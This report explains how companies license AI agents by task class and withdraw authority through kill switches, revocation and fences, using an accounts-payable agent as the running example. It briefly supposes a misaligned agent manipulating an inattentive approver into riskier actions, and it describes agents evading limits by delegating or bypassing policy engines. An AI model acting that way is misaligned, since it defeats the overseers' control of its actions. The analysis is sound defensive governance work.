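# Kill Switches and Task-Class Licenses for Enterprise AI Agents

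## What task-class licenses and kill switches are

A task-class license is revocable permission for a particular AI agent to do one class of task, at a stated level of autonomy and within stated limits. A kill switch is a control that halts an agent, or removes its means of acting, without needing the agent's consent. Companies now let AI agents send messages, change records, move money and deploy code, so somebody has to decide which of these an agent may do alone, and how to take that authority back quickly. "Task-class license" is not a settled term. Engineers, vendors and standards writers speak of grants, scopes, certificates, autonomy levels and authority envelopes, often meaning much the same thing. "Kill switch" is a common term, but people use it for several different controls.

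### How an enterprise agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out actions toward a goal. The model itself only produces text, some of which is requests to tools, such as to fetch a purchase order or send an email. The surrounding program executes each request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that many of these tools are wrappers around interfaces that business software already has. To the server, the agent is another client application. It needs credentials, which are keys or tokens that the server accepts as proof of who is asking and what they may do. An agent can therefore reach whatever its credentials give access to, which may be much more than its instructions mention.

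An accounts-payable agent, for example, handles the bills that suppliers send to a company. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, compares it with the purchase order and the record of goods received, drafts a payment and sends the instruction to a payment system, which holds it in a queue for the bank. A larger deployment may split the job among sub-agents, agents that another agent starts to do part of the work. The work can be in several places at once: the agent's own loop, a sub-agent, a job scheduled for the evening and a queue on someone else's server.

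An effect is a change that the agent makes outside itself, such as sending a payment or deleting a record. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) dates an effect from its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer undo it by itself. An email reaches this point when it is handed over for delivery, and a payment reaches it with the request that captures the money. Abandoning the work before then does little harm. A request that is still waiting for approval is not yet an effect.

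### Authorizing everything, or one class at a time

The simplest way to authorize an agent is to approve it once for everything its account can reach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a scenario in which this goes wrong. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's access. The attacker can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity. The agent's access is too broad, and a permission can become outdated long before anyone reviews it again.

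Authorization by task class is based on the work an agent does rather than the account it uses. A task class is a set of tasks similar enough in effect, reversibility and possible loss that a company can sensibly authorize them together. The six agencies recommend the elements of a task-class license, though they don't use the term "license": classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, widening its autonomy in steps, and narrowing it again after failures.

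The accounts-payable agent has four task classes.

| Task class | Effect | What an error costs | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices | A status on an invoice record | Staff time, a late fee, or a false invoice one step nearer to payment | Yes, by running the match again |
| Draft payments | A proposal in an approval queue | A reviewer's time, or a bad payment if the reviewer misses the fault | Yes, until someone releases the payment |
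| Release payments up to $10,000 to known suppliers | Money leaves the account | Up to $10,000 each time, for as long as the fault goes unnoticed | Only until the payment commits; after that, recovery depends on the bank and the recipient |
| Change a supplier's bank details | A new account number on the supplier's record | Later payments to that supplier go to the wrong account, whatever their size | The record, yes; money already sent, often not |

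Other sources draw similar lines for payments. *MasDrift* (2026), a test of whether groups of agents stay within the authority a user gave them, includes a vendor-payment task with permissions set tool by tool. The agents may query the payment queue, retrieve purchase orders and receiving records, check for anomalies and draft a batch straight away. They need the user's explicit approval to issue the payments, email the confirmations or post to the ledger. According to a Gulf News commentary, a company can let an agent check invoices without also letting it send payments or edit the account numbers on file for suppliers.

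The risk of the last class in the table is easy to underestimate, because a change of bank details edits only one field and looks about as harmless in a log as a corrected postcode. The limit on the release class ("known suppliers") works only if the supplier's record is correct. An agent with both licenses can put a stranger's account number on a known supplier's record and then pay the stranger $10,000, and both steps are permitted. So a company has to assess the combination as well as each class alone.

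A license also sets the agent's autonomy level, which is how much it may do before a person must approve, from drafting only to acting unattended. An approval gate is the point where an action waits for that person. The agent's authority envelope is everything it may currently do, with its limits on amount, resource, time and delegation. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol design, describes an agent that pays a routine $3,800 invoice to an established vendor without asking anyone. A $50,000 payment to a new vendor goes to a person with the authority to approve it, and her approval covers only that transaction. The agent's standing authority doesn't change, so under this design repeated approvals never widen its license.

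Limits also change while the agent is working. In one *DEPUTYBENCH* task (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice elsewhere in the company's records lowers it to 50,000, and the right answer depends on whether the notice has taken effect. Okta, which sells identity-management software, describes a procurement agent that may approve invoices up to $10,000. The software checks the user's current approval limit at each action. According to Okta, an access token lets the agent into a system but does not govern what it does there.

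South argues that if every action needed approval, people would face thousands of requests and begin to approve them by reflex. Task classes are a compromise between a single blanket approval and a separate approval for each action, and they have some of the weaknesses of both. South also points out that authorizing a flexible agent in advance is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege (giving a program only the access that its present task needs), because nobody knows beforehand exactly what the agent will need. For some organizations, task classes may already allow too much. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading excludes the last two rows of the table.

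A task-class license is a decision about authority inside a business process, made by the company that runs the agent or by an outside certifier on its behalf. The word "license" also has two unrelated senses. A software seat license entitles an employee to use a product and determines what the company pays the vendor. A government permit to build or release AI models would bind the developer, whatever tasks its customers later give an agent. The United States has no such permit under the executive order of June 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) quotes the order's section on frontier models, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

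### Stopping is not undoing

TechTarget, a trade publication, places the kill switch outside the model's reasoning loop, so that the agent cannot ignore or disable it, and lists several things that go by the name. A hard stop ends the agent's processes and connections and revokes its keys. A softer version suspends one session or one queue, and a circuit breaker trips by itself when, say, spending passes a threshold. It helps to keep four terms apart:

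- A **pause** suspends work that may later resume.
- **Revocation** cancels a credential or grant, so that other systems no longer accept it.
- A **kill switch** halts the agent or removes its means of acting, and may use revocation to do so.
- **Rollback** restores an earlier state of a record or system.

Only rollback can undo what an agent has already done. It works when the company holds the old state, as with its own supplier database, but not when the action has already reached someone else, as with a payment or a sent email.

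Even the forward-looking part is harder than the names suggest. Khan lists what an operator reasonably expects: no gated effect happens while a run waits for approval, a rejected effect never happens, no effect happens twice after a resume, and no effect happens after the operator has seen the run stop. An effect that breaks the last expectation is a late effect. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) records a clear case in which the tester interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. The program immediately reported that the command had aborted before completion, but in all three trials the command kept running and finished its side effect.

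Suppose an operator kills the accounts-payable agent at ten in the morning. Two payment instructions are in the payment system's queue, a sub-agent is writing to a supplier, and a batch is due at five. The agent's loop ends, but the queued payments still go out unless the payment system has a fence, which is a check in the system that carries out an action that refuses requests made under withdrawn authority. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with shutting down agents under test, lists the same kinds of leftovers (delegated work, scheduled actions, programs that run independently). It also describes a worse one, a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would trigger that task, so the operator has to disable the task before stopping the agent.

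Bad information from an agent can also remain in use after the agent is stopped. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a smart-home service in which a planning agent issued a corrupted schedule and an assistant read it. Blocking the planner's output after that made no difference, and 13 wrong lamp commands per run still went through, as many as with no intervention. The problem is worse in accounts payable, because the reader may be a person. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details before it is killed, the false account number stays on file, and a clerk may pay into it the next month.

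Then there is the money that has already gone. Suppose the agent releases *r* payments an hour, none larger than *L*, that *d* hours pass before anyone notices a fault, and that *s* more hours pass before the stop takes hold at the payment system. The most that the agent can misdirect is

*L* × *r* × (*d* + *s*).

As an invented example, if an agent can make 20 payments an hour of up to $10,000 each, and half an hour passes between a fault and an effective stop, the exposure is $100,000. A faster switch shortens only *s*, the time the stop itself takes. If most of the half hour passed before anyone noticed the fault, better monitoring would help more. A cap on the day's total would limit the loss no matter how long the stop took.

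Vendors that sell a kill switch tend to mean a way to revoke an agent's access. Okta offers administrators a single console action that cuts an agent's access across connected resources. This is useful for agents that connect through Okta, but Okta also says that most AI coding assistants get in through hard-coded tokens and keys in configuration files, which a switch at the identity provider would presumably miss.

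Stopping too much is also a failure, since suppliers go unpaid and staff have to sort out half-finished batches by hand. Task classes let the company withdraw less at once, for example by revoking the license to release payments while leaving invoice matching running. But somebody must have the authority to decide this. Perez argues that a kill switch is more an institutional practice than a button. Besides the technical means, it needs rules on who may stop what, on which evidence, and whose knowledge counts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants teams to decide before deployment who approves an agent's access and who can stop it.

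### Two questions, and the evidence for them

A company that wants to license an agent by task class needs evidence that justifies granting the class to that agent, and evidence that it can withdraw the grant before the commit point of the effects that matter. How strong each must be depends on the other. If an effect waits in a queue for an hour, a good stop can make up for some doubt about the agent. If the effect commits at once, the stop can only prevent the next one, so the decision to grant the license has to rest almost entirely on the first kind of evidence.

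The evidence includes formal designs and controlled experiments. Formal designs show what follows if their assumptions hold. Zhan and colleagues, for instance, prove that no contaminated action gets out after a certain moment, provided that every registered action passes through their software and the alert named the right source. Controlled experiments put agents or their control software through prepared situations. Khan's tests use the smallest program that can exhibit each fault, so they show that the fault exists and how it arises, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

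Incident records are closer to ordinary use, but they include only what somebody noticed and reported. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm by whether anything stopped the system. Surveys are quicker to collect but easier to slant. Okta, which sells tools for governing agents, cites one in which 90% of organizations have no way to govern what their agents in production are doing. Older industries have a much longer record with emergency stops, and Perez draws on escalators, process plants and railways. The comparison is weakest where an agent works around the stop, because a train resists braking only through its momentum. Legal texts, such as the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveys, establish who must have a stop, but whether it works has to be tested.

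## Designs for granting autonomy by task class

Several groups have published designs for deciding which tasks an agent may do alone, and they follow much the same outline. A company defines a class of task, writes down what the agent may do, monitors its work at a lower level of autonomy, and has someone approve each increase. If the results get worse, the agent loses the permission. The designs differ in what counts as evidence, what triggers a demotion, and who decides. Most are proposals with a prototype at best, so for now they can be judged mainly on their logic.

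### Drawing the classes

In a well-drawn task class, success at one task is a reason to expect success at the others, and failure at any of them does about the same amount of harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter when delegating it to an agent, and a few of them matter most for drawing classes. Reversibility separates drafting an email from sending it, though the two are almost the same job for a language model. Criticality is how bad a failure would be. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. Anyone can compare an invoice with its purchase order, but it takes an experienced buyer to judge whether a supplier's excuse for a price rise is credible, so a company finds out slowly whether an agent judges such excuses well. Tasks that need a lot of sensitive background data also expose more when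 they go wrong.

Where the agent works also matters. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies adopting agents, distinguishes agents that stay inside one organization, agents that meet other organizations' agents on a shared platform, and agents that deal across platforms with no central authority. An accounts-payable agent might ask a warehouse colleague or the supplier's agent about a late delivery. The work is similar, but it may not know what the supplier's agent has authority to agree to.

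These criteria would probably split the class "release payments up to $10,000 to known suppliers" into domestic and foreign payments. Foreign payments involve currency conversion and may be harder to recall, so a good record on domestic payments is weak evidence about them. Splitting the class further by day of the week would not help.

### What goes into a license

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, a method for preparing agent deployments, give a compact list of contents for what they call an Agent Operating Envelope. It covers permitted and prohibited actions, required approvals, the accounts, data, tools and counterparties in scope, operating limits, duration, and the conditions for escalation and revocation. The World Economic Forum has a longer record in seven parts, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which also holds the evidence for the permission, the names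 of its owners, a log of incidents and changes, and a schedule for re-authorization. Put together, a license to release payments might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Entry | Releasing payments |
|---|---|
| Agent | The accounts-payable agent, with the model, prompts and tools that the company tested |
| Permitted action | Release a matched payment to a domestic supplier on file |
| Prohibited action | Edit a supplier record |
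| Limits | $10,000 a payment, $60,000 a day |
| Autonomy level | Unattended within the limits; approval gate above them |
| Duration | 90 days |
| Delegation | None |
| Evidence | Supervised runs, with dates, results and agent version |
| Suspension | Any payment to a wrong account, or any change of model |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, who may suspend the license alone |

The delegation entry needs a rule for agents that call other agents. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, a sub-agent may use only the permissions it shares with the agent that called it. If the caller has a $10,000 limit on releasing payments and the sub-agent a $25,000 limit, the sub-agent may release up to $10,000 on that job. Without such a rule, an agent could get around its own limit by passing the job to an agent with broader permissions.

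Cuneo and colleagues rate autonomy from 0 (retrieve and summarize) to 4 (coordinate broad mandates under supervision), but they treat the envelope, not the number, as the actual permission. In their worked example, a fictional bank's assistant would sit at level 2. It could read accounts and prepare payments freely, but the client would approve each payment in the bank's own interface. Each approval would cover one payee, amount, currency and date, among other details, and changing any of them would require a new approval. The bank has not yet tested the assistant, so it authorizes only engineering and evaluation, and level 2 remains a goal.

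### Certificates for a level of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An *operator* plans and does the work, with the agent helping on request. A *collaborator* shares the planning and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose the level separately from the agent's abilities, for example by building a very capable agent that still asks before each step.

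Under one proposal, a third party would issue an autonomy certificate that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent with a given model, prompts and tools may operate in a given environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent acts at the claimed level and no higher. Autonomy cases are based on safety cases, which are similar arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The third party would run private tests and either grant the certificate or send the case back.

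Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it misses the pass mark, it tries again with a standby user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. Placing an agent at the bottom level takes five rounds, so they advise starting from a guess.

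The test measures how much help an agent needs, but the certificate is supposed to limit how much the agent does without asking. If an agent could manage alone, the issuer has to check that it still asks, even when going ahead would be easier. The certificate is also coarser than a task-class license. It applies to an agent in an environment, so a single level might have to cover both matching invoices and changing bank details.

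### Promotion by correction rate

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out an explicit rule for moving an agent up and down. An agent holds a separate state for each skill. It begins by only observing, then drafts in a sandbox where a person reviews everything, then produces work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The move from observing to drafting needs only a person's authorization after an observation period. For later promotions, the software divides the agent's outputs on that skill into successive windows and computes a correction rate for each:

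*correction rate* = *outputs that needed a human correction* / *outputs in the window*.

The agent moves up one state if all of these hold:

- The rate in the latest window is lower than the rate three windows earlier.
- The rate is at or below a fixed threshold.
- If the company has a validated automatic quality scorer, a set share of the outputs in the window reach its pass mark.
- A person has recorded an authorization.

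The software demotes a skill automatically when the correction rate exceeds a limit or when the inputs look too different from those the agent has handled before. To regain the higher level, the agent has to meet the whole rule again, with a new authorization.

Weber and Taneja don't specify the window size or the threshold. With windows of 100 outputs and a 5% threshold, for example, reviewers might correct 12, 9, 6 and 3 outputs in four successive windows. The fourth window would pass because its 3% correction rate is below both the threshold and the 12% rate three windows earlier. If there is no scorer, the only remaining requirement is the signature.

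Three corrections in 100 is weak evidence, though. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the agent's true rate could be well above the threshold. An agent with a true rate of 8.5% would still have five or fewer corrections in about one window in seven. The rule sets no limit on attempts, and such an agent has roughly even odds of passing at least once in five windows. Larger windows would help, as would requiring an agent to pass two in a row.

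Because the first condition requires the correction rate to be strictly lower than it was three windows earlier, an agent that needs two corrections in every window never qualifies, and neither does one that never needs any. Requiring improvement makes sense for an agent that starts badly, but a company would have to waive the condition for one that was good from the beginning.

The rate also counts a misplaced comma in a payment note the same as a wrong account number. Cuneo and colleagues warn that an aggregate accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors. For payments, it would be safer to count the serious errors separately and allow none.

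A company can calculate how long an agent's clean record has to be. An agent with error rate *p* completes *n* independent runs without an error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a company sees no errors in *n* runs, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the company can conclude only that the rate is below about 3%. To conclude that it is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000.

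A trial of 3,000 supervised runs may be feasible for releasing payments. At 20 payments an hour, it takes 150 hours, or about four working weeks. But if suppliers change their bank details ten times a week, 3,000 clean changes take almost six years. These changes are the most dangerous class in the process, and evidence about them accumulates most slowly. A company can gather evidence faster with test cases, but the rule of three assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, and a fraudster will look for the kind of request that the agent handles worst. An approval gate is therefore better for this class than a longer trial.

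### When old evidence stops counting

A record of good work shows what an agent did under certain conditions, so *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for robots in places such as care homes, limits each permission to specific conditions. Each grant covers one robot, one task class and one site. It lists the robot's autonomy level, classes for its environment and how closely it interacts physically with people, its learning mode, and the grant's status (provisional, earned, suspended or revoked). Some entries limit others. For example, a robot that physically assists people may not go beyond supervised work, whatever its record, and one that keeps learning on site cannot reach the higher autonomy levels.

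The environment classes run from controlled industrial sites through certified institutions to private homes, and evidence from one class never counts towards a grant in a harder one. A thousand good hours in a nursing home, for example, do not count towards a grant in a private home. Applied to the accounts-payable agent, this rule would disregard its record in a test copy of the payment system once it goes live, or its record with domestic suppliers when it starts paying foreign ones. Disregarding the domestic record seems right, but disregarding the test record may be too strict, because a test copy of software can be much closer to the live system than a nursing home is to a private home.

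In their care-home example, Eide and Holt would let a meal-delivery robot earn a higher level after at least 400 supervised hours, with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, a 98% score for following a required sequence of fallback steps, and no unresolved serious incident. They present these numbers as proposals that have not been validated empirically. The limit allows one intervention in 400 hours. But by the rule of three, even 400 hours without an intervention would only show that the rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Showing that it is below 0.25 would take about 1,200 hours without one. Demotion is quicker, since a robot that fails its maintenance conditions drops one level automatically, a near miss suspends the grant, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it.

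Software offers a different kind of evidence because a program can often check the agent's work. In *Soei*, a design for overseeing coding agents, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) propose five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent earns a level for one task class at a time by passing a gate based largely on independent checks of its work. They also measured how often such checks happen in 45 sessions of one developer using one coding product. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the mark.

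Only 42% of those completion marks were backed by a check, and Khan and Kumar K S propose 95% as the target for letting agents build on each other's work. These rates come from one person's sessions and will differ elsewhere. The prototype also records only that a check ran, not whether the code passed, so a failed test counts as proof. Fixing this is first on the paper's list of improvements. Still, the measurement is a good reason not to promote an agent based on its own reports of success.

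*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) treats outdated evidence more generally and separates two requirements. Evidence is *valid* if it is still sound in itself, and *applicable* if the conditions it assumes still hold. Only evidence that meets both requirements supports the agent's authority envelope. The software determines how much authority the remaining evidence justifies under the company's policy, up to a ceiling the company has set.

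In the example, the owner of a trading agent has tested it for autonomous trading under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. When a severe disruption hits the market, the agent hasn't changed, but its test results no longer apply, so the envelope shrinks to smaller positions, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. It can expand once the results apply again. For accounts payable, the trigger might be a switch to a new bank or a wave of invoice fraud in the industry. Shajari also numbers the versions of the envelope, so that a system can reject an action approved under an old one, and has tested the design on simulated trading.

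Envelopes like this can't always be ranked by how much autonomy they grant. Shajari counts one envelope as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive on any dimension. Raising the payment limit to $20,000 while adding an approval gate is therefore neither a promotion nor a demotion, and a company has to judge the result as a new license.

The weakness is that the software can respond only to changes that it observes and that somebody has linked to the evidence. If nobody recorded that the payment tests assumed invoices in English, the software will not respond when the first batch in Polish arrives.

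### When reviewers stop checking

Promoting agents for having few corrections can mislead a company, because a reviewer who has stopped reading also makes few corrections. The recorded correction rate is the agent's true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewer catches. An improving agent would produce the earlier record of 12, 9, 6 and 3 corrections over four windows. An agent whose true error rate stays at 12% would produce the same record, and be promoted, if its reviewer grew tired and caught all the errors in the first window, three quarters in the second, half in the third and a quarter in the fourth.

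Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend monitoring reviewers as well as agents, by periodically seeding the review queue with outputs that have known faults. If the reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted faults, the agent's true rate is more likely about 6% than the recorded 3%, so the agent fails the 5% threshold. Twenty faults give only a rough correction. The reviewer's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, which puts the agent's rate somewhere between 4% and 11%, even before allowing for the small window. The planted faults also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones.

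The World Economic Forum also proposes rotating approvers, setting time limits for escalation that suit the agent's speed, and prioritizing actions with serious consequences for human review. The last probably matters most, because it can reduce the number of approvals instead of relying on people to stay alert through all of them. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually get an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

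Seeded checks help while a person still reviews everything. In the top state of the Digital Apprentice, where the agent has the most freedom, people step in only for exceptions, so the correction rate may fall because nobody is checking the work. Automatic demotion then loses much of the data it relies on. The company would have to keep auditing a sample of finished work, as Khan and Kumar K S propose for their second-highest level.

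### When permitted tasks combine

Licensing tasks one by one can miss risks that arise when an agent combines them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. The agent may have permission for both steps, and neither looks wrong alone, but together they may leak confidential data. Ordinary access control cannot catch this because it usually considers only who is asking and the type of action. The accounts-payable agent has the same problem if it is allowed both to edit bank details and to release payments.

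One design judges each action by the steps that led to it. Before an action runs, a policy engine checks the agent's identity, its previous steps, the proposed next step and a shared record of what other agents have done. Each policy returns a probability that the proposed step would break a rule. One policy might block an external email unless an earlier step was a human approval. Another might score the email by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, so that data rated 3 on a scale of 4 gives 0.75. The shared record is needed when the steps are split between agents, such as when a bank's advisory agent accesses confidential deal data and then delegates a task to the bank's trading agent.

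For accounts payable, a single policy would close the gap by blocking payments to any supplier whose bank details an agent changed in the last 30 days, unless a person has confirmed the new account by telephone. This policy works even if one agent changes the details and another makes the payment.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and they concede that an agent that can write and run code might bypass the engine. Someone must also identify each bad combination of tasks in advance. Four task classes make 12 ordered pairs and 20 classes make 380, before counting longer sequences. Nobody will review all of them, but a company can start with the pairs in which one task writes a record that the other relies on.

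Combinations across several agents are harder still, and Shajari leaves them to future work. The World Economic Forum would authorize cooperating agents as one system, but warns that parts that pass their individual tests can still break policy together. This risk is probably the most serious objection to task classes, and path policies address only part of it.

### When the agent changes

Companies revise prompts and add tools, and vendors replace models, so a license may rest on evidence about an agent that has since changed. Under the scheme of Feng and colleagues, a change to the agent's specification or environment can invalidate its certificate, and the developer then has to renew it, with a faster procedure for minor updates. Kaptein and colleagues would store a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition and check that it still matches at the start of every task. This would detect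 an edited prompt, but presumably not a change to a hosted model if the vendor kept the same name.

Strict renewal could keep an agent on probation permanently. The release license needs about four weeks of supervised payments, so an agent that gets a new model every month would hardly ever hold it. One solution, from Khan and Kumar K S, is to replay the same tasks on the new version and compare the results. A company could rerun 3,000 stored invoices instead of waiting for 3,000 new ones. Replay cannot show how suppliers or colleagues would have reacted if the new version had acted differently, but invoice matching and payment release involve few such reactions. A cautious company would drop the agent one level when the model changes and restore it after a good replay. This fits the principle of Cuneo and colleagues that narrowing an agent's authority can be a protective response, while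 widening it requires a new decision.

The Digital Apprentice has a subtler version of the problem. Each correction goes into a memory that steers later outputs, so the agent's behaviour shifts within hours even though the model stays the same. Because the agent in the fourth window differs slightly from the agent in the first, a company cannot pool all 400 outputs to get a tighter estimate.

### What fine classes cost

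Every license needs an owner, supporting evidence and a review date. Ten agents with eight task classes each need 80 licenses, and if each license lasts 90 days, somebody has to renew more than one every working day. Reviewers with that workload may well start approving renewals by reflex, the problem task classes were supposed to prevent.

Fine classes also divide the evidence. If each class needs 3,000 clean runs, splitting one class into ten raises the total to 30,000. Coarse classes can hide how little evidence there is for some of the tasks they include. If 30 of 3,000 clean payments went abroad, the record shows an error rate below 0.1% for payments of that mix, but only below about 10% for foreign payments.

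Tomašev and colleagues note that for tasks with serious consequences, the cost of monitoring and assurance may make it cheaper to use a human. Where an agent is still cheaper, a company can spend selectively on these controls. The World Economic Forum lets the level of detail in records vary with risk, and Cuneo and colleagues allow teams to reuse tests and evidence after checking that they still apply, but never the authorization itself. In accounts payable, matching invoices and drafting payments could share one broad license. Narrow licenses are worth their cost for actions that send money out of the account or change a supplier record.

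### Who should issue the license

In the World Economic Forum's design, the company that deploys the agent issues the license to itself, and its risk, compliance and legal functions approve what the business side requests. An internal issuer knows the workflow, can see live results and can suspend the license the same day. But it also has an interest in the outcome. For example, a head of accounts payable who has promised savings from automation will consider a 3% correction rate good enough.

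Feng and colleagues want an outside issuer, which could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR (which evaluates AI models), or a company. An outsider can compare agents from many developers and has no savings target to meet. But it tests a private copy of the agent, not the deploying company's own supplier file, limits and staff. A commercial issuer that depends on developers' fees would also have a reason to be lenient.

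Pilot ratings and clinical privileges already tie a person's permission to particular kinds of work. In Eide and Holt's design for robots, an independent body certifies what the robot can do, and the site operator, with a named responsible person, decides what it may do there. Under the same division for enterprise agents, an outside body would test what is common to all customers, such as whether the agent reliably waits at an approval gate and resists instructions planted in an invoice. The company using the agent would set the task classes, amounts and dates, and would collect its own evidence for each.

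A supplier cannot inspect its customer's internal records, so when its agent negotiates with the customer's accounts-payable agent, the supplier has to take the customer's word for what that agent may agree to. The World Economic Forum suggests that an "agent passport" may be necessary, a credential that other organizations can check for an agent's identity and authorization.

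## Designs for withdrawing authority from a running agent

A company can withdraw an agent's authority at several points, from the program that starts the agent to the system that sends payments. Withdrawing it at any one point stops only some of the work. It is harder to know when everything has stopped, because payments may still be in progress after the agent has stopped acting.

### Where a stop can act

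For the accounts-payable agent, there are at least seven places to act.

| Where the stop acts | What it stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| New runs | Another start, on the machines that the block covers | The run in progress, and copies on other machines |
| One tool or task class | New calls to, say, the payment tool | Payments the tool has already accepted, and any other route to the same effect |
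| Credentials | Requests that a server checks against the revoked credential | Other credentials derived from it, and work that no server will check again |
| The system that commits the effect | Every later attempt under the withdrawn authority | Effects that committed before the fence, or that go through a system without one |
| The agent's process | The agent's own loop | Sub-agents elsewhere, queues, scheduled jobs and valid credentials |
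| The network | New traffic to and from the agent's machine | Work on other machines, and changes to files on its own |
| The model, at its provider | The agent's next decision | A command in progress, queued work, and an agent that can switch to another model |

A fence is the only design that doesn't require finding every copy of the agent. If a sub-agent, a retry and a scheduled batch job all try to make payments under the withdrawn authority, the payment system refuses all three. But every system that can carry out the agent's actions needs its own fence, and a company can't install one in its bank's systems.

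The stops also differ in how much else they interrupt. Cutting off a model provider, for example, may halt all of the company's agents that use it.

### How commercial kill switches work

Okta's switch acts on credentials. Okta advertises it as a single action in its console, but its support site lists three components for an administrator to disable: the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues its tokens. After that, the agent can't get new tokens. The tokens it already holds still work until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them explicitly, so the agent may still be able to make payments after all three components are disabled.

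Another gap arises when other software issues its own credentials. Okta's *Universal Logout revocations*, which documents a feature for signing users out, notes that each app manages the cookies and tokens it issues. If a payment system checks an Okta token once and then opens its own session for the agent, disabling the agent at Okta may not end that session. Suspicious behavior also does not trigger the switch, so a person has to activate it. Okta lists an automatic trigger as "coming soon".

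The security software company CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on November 3, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. According to CrowdStrike's press release, an authorized administrator can use it to stop a running agent, prevent the agent from restarting on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut the agent's access to the company network. The software records each action.

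In the launch version, the stop acts at a gateway, a server that handles traffic between agents and AI models. The release also describes terminating an agent where it runs, which seems to mean ending a process on an employee's computer, but control on the computer is to follow "soon". CrowdStrike's *AI Security and Safety* product page describes cutting off access to chosen models and providers, with enforcement by type of agent still to come. The first version therefore seems closer to the last row of the table than to the fifth. Cutting off a provider this way would presumably also stop harmless agents that reach it through the same gateway.

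The product's block on new runs is more selective. SiliconANGLE reported that administrators list the agents that may run on a managed computer, and the software blocks any others. It would not be able to block an agent on an unmanaged computer or in another company's cloud.

Nvidia's Sentry monitors agents from separate hardware, so an agent that has taken over its own machine would still have to get past a second one. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Sentry runs on a data processing unit, a chip that handles network traffic. In one of Nvidia's server designs, this chip sits on the path between an agent and its model. If the agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry can quarantine and stop it. NVIDIA (2026) compares the approach to web browsers, which made the internet safer once they stopped trusting the code in web pages.

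Sentry is an optional part of a reference design, a blueprint for others to build from, and needs supported hardware. OpenShell, the software half of the platform, is already available as open source. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes a supervisor program beside each agent's sandbox that checks outgoing requests against the company's policy. Neither Sentry nor OpenShell can recall a payment already in the bank's queue.

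Several smaller vendors offer narrower ways to stop an agent. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists one from Straiker that can suspend a single agent or withdraw its access to particular tools, and one from JetStream Security that disables an agent without disturbing others. The article describes these features but reports no test of what keeps running afterwards.

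### Why a quiet agent may still act

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case in which a payment is still in progress even though the operator has accurate reports that the task was cancelled, the agent's token was revoked, and its process exited.

Two grants of authority, A and B, support one shared worker. Zhu and Wang call these grants roots because other permissions derive from them. In a finance department, A might cover accounts payable, B might cover payroll, and the worker might be a payment service that both use. Before the shutdown, an agent working under A queues a message and makes a reservation with a provider, such as asking the bank to set funds aside. The operator then takes every step described above. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the shared worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a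 payment.

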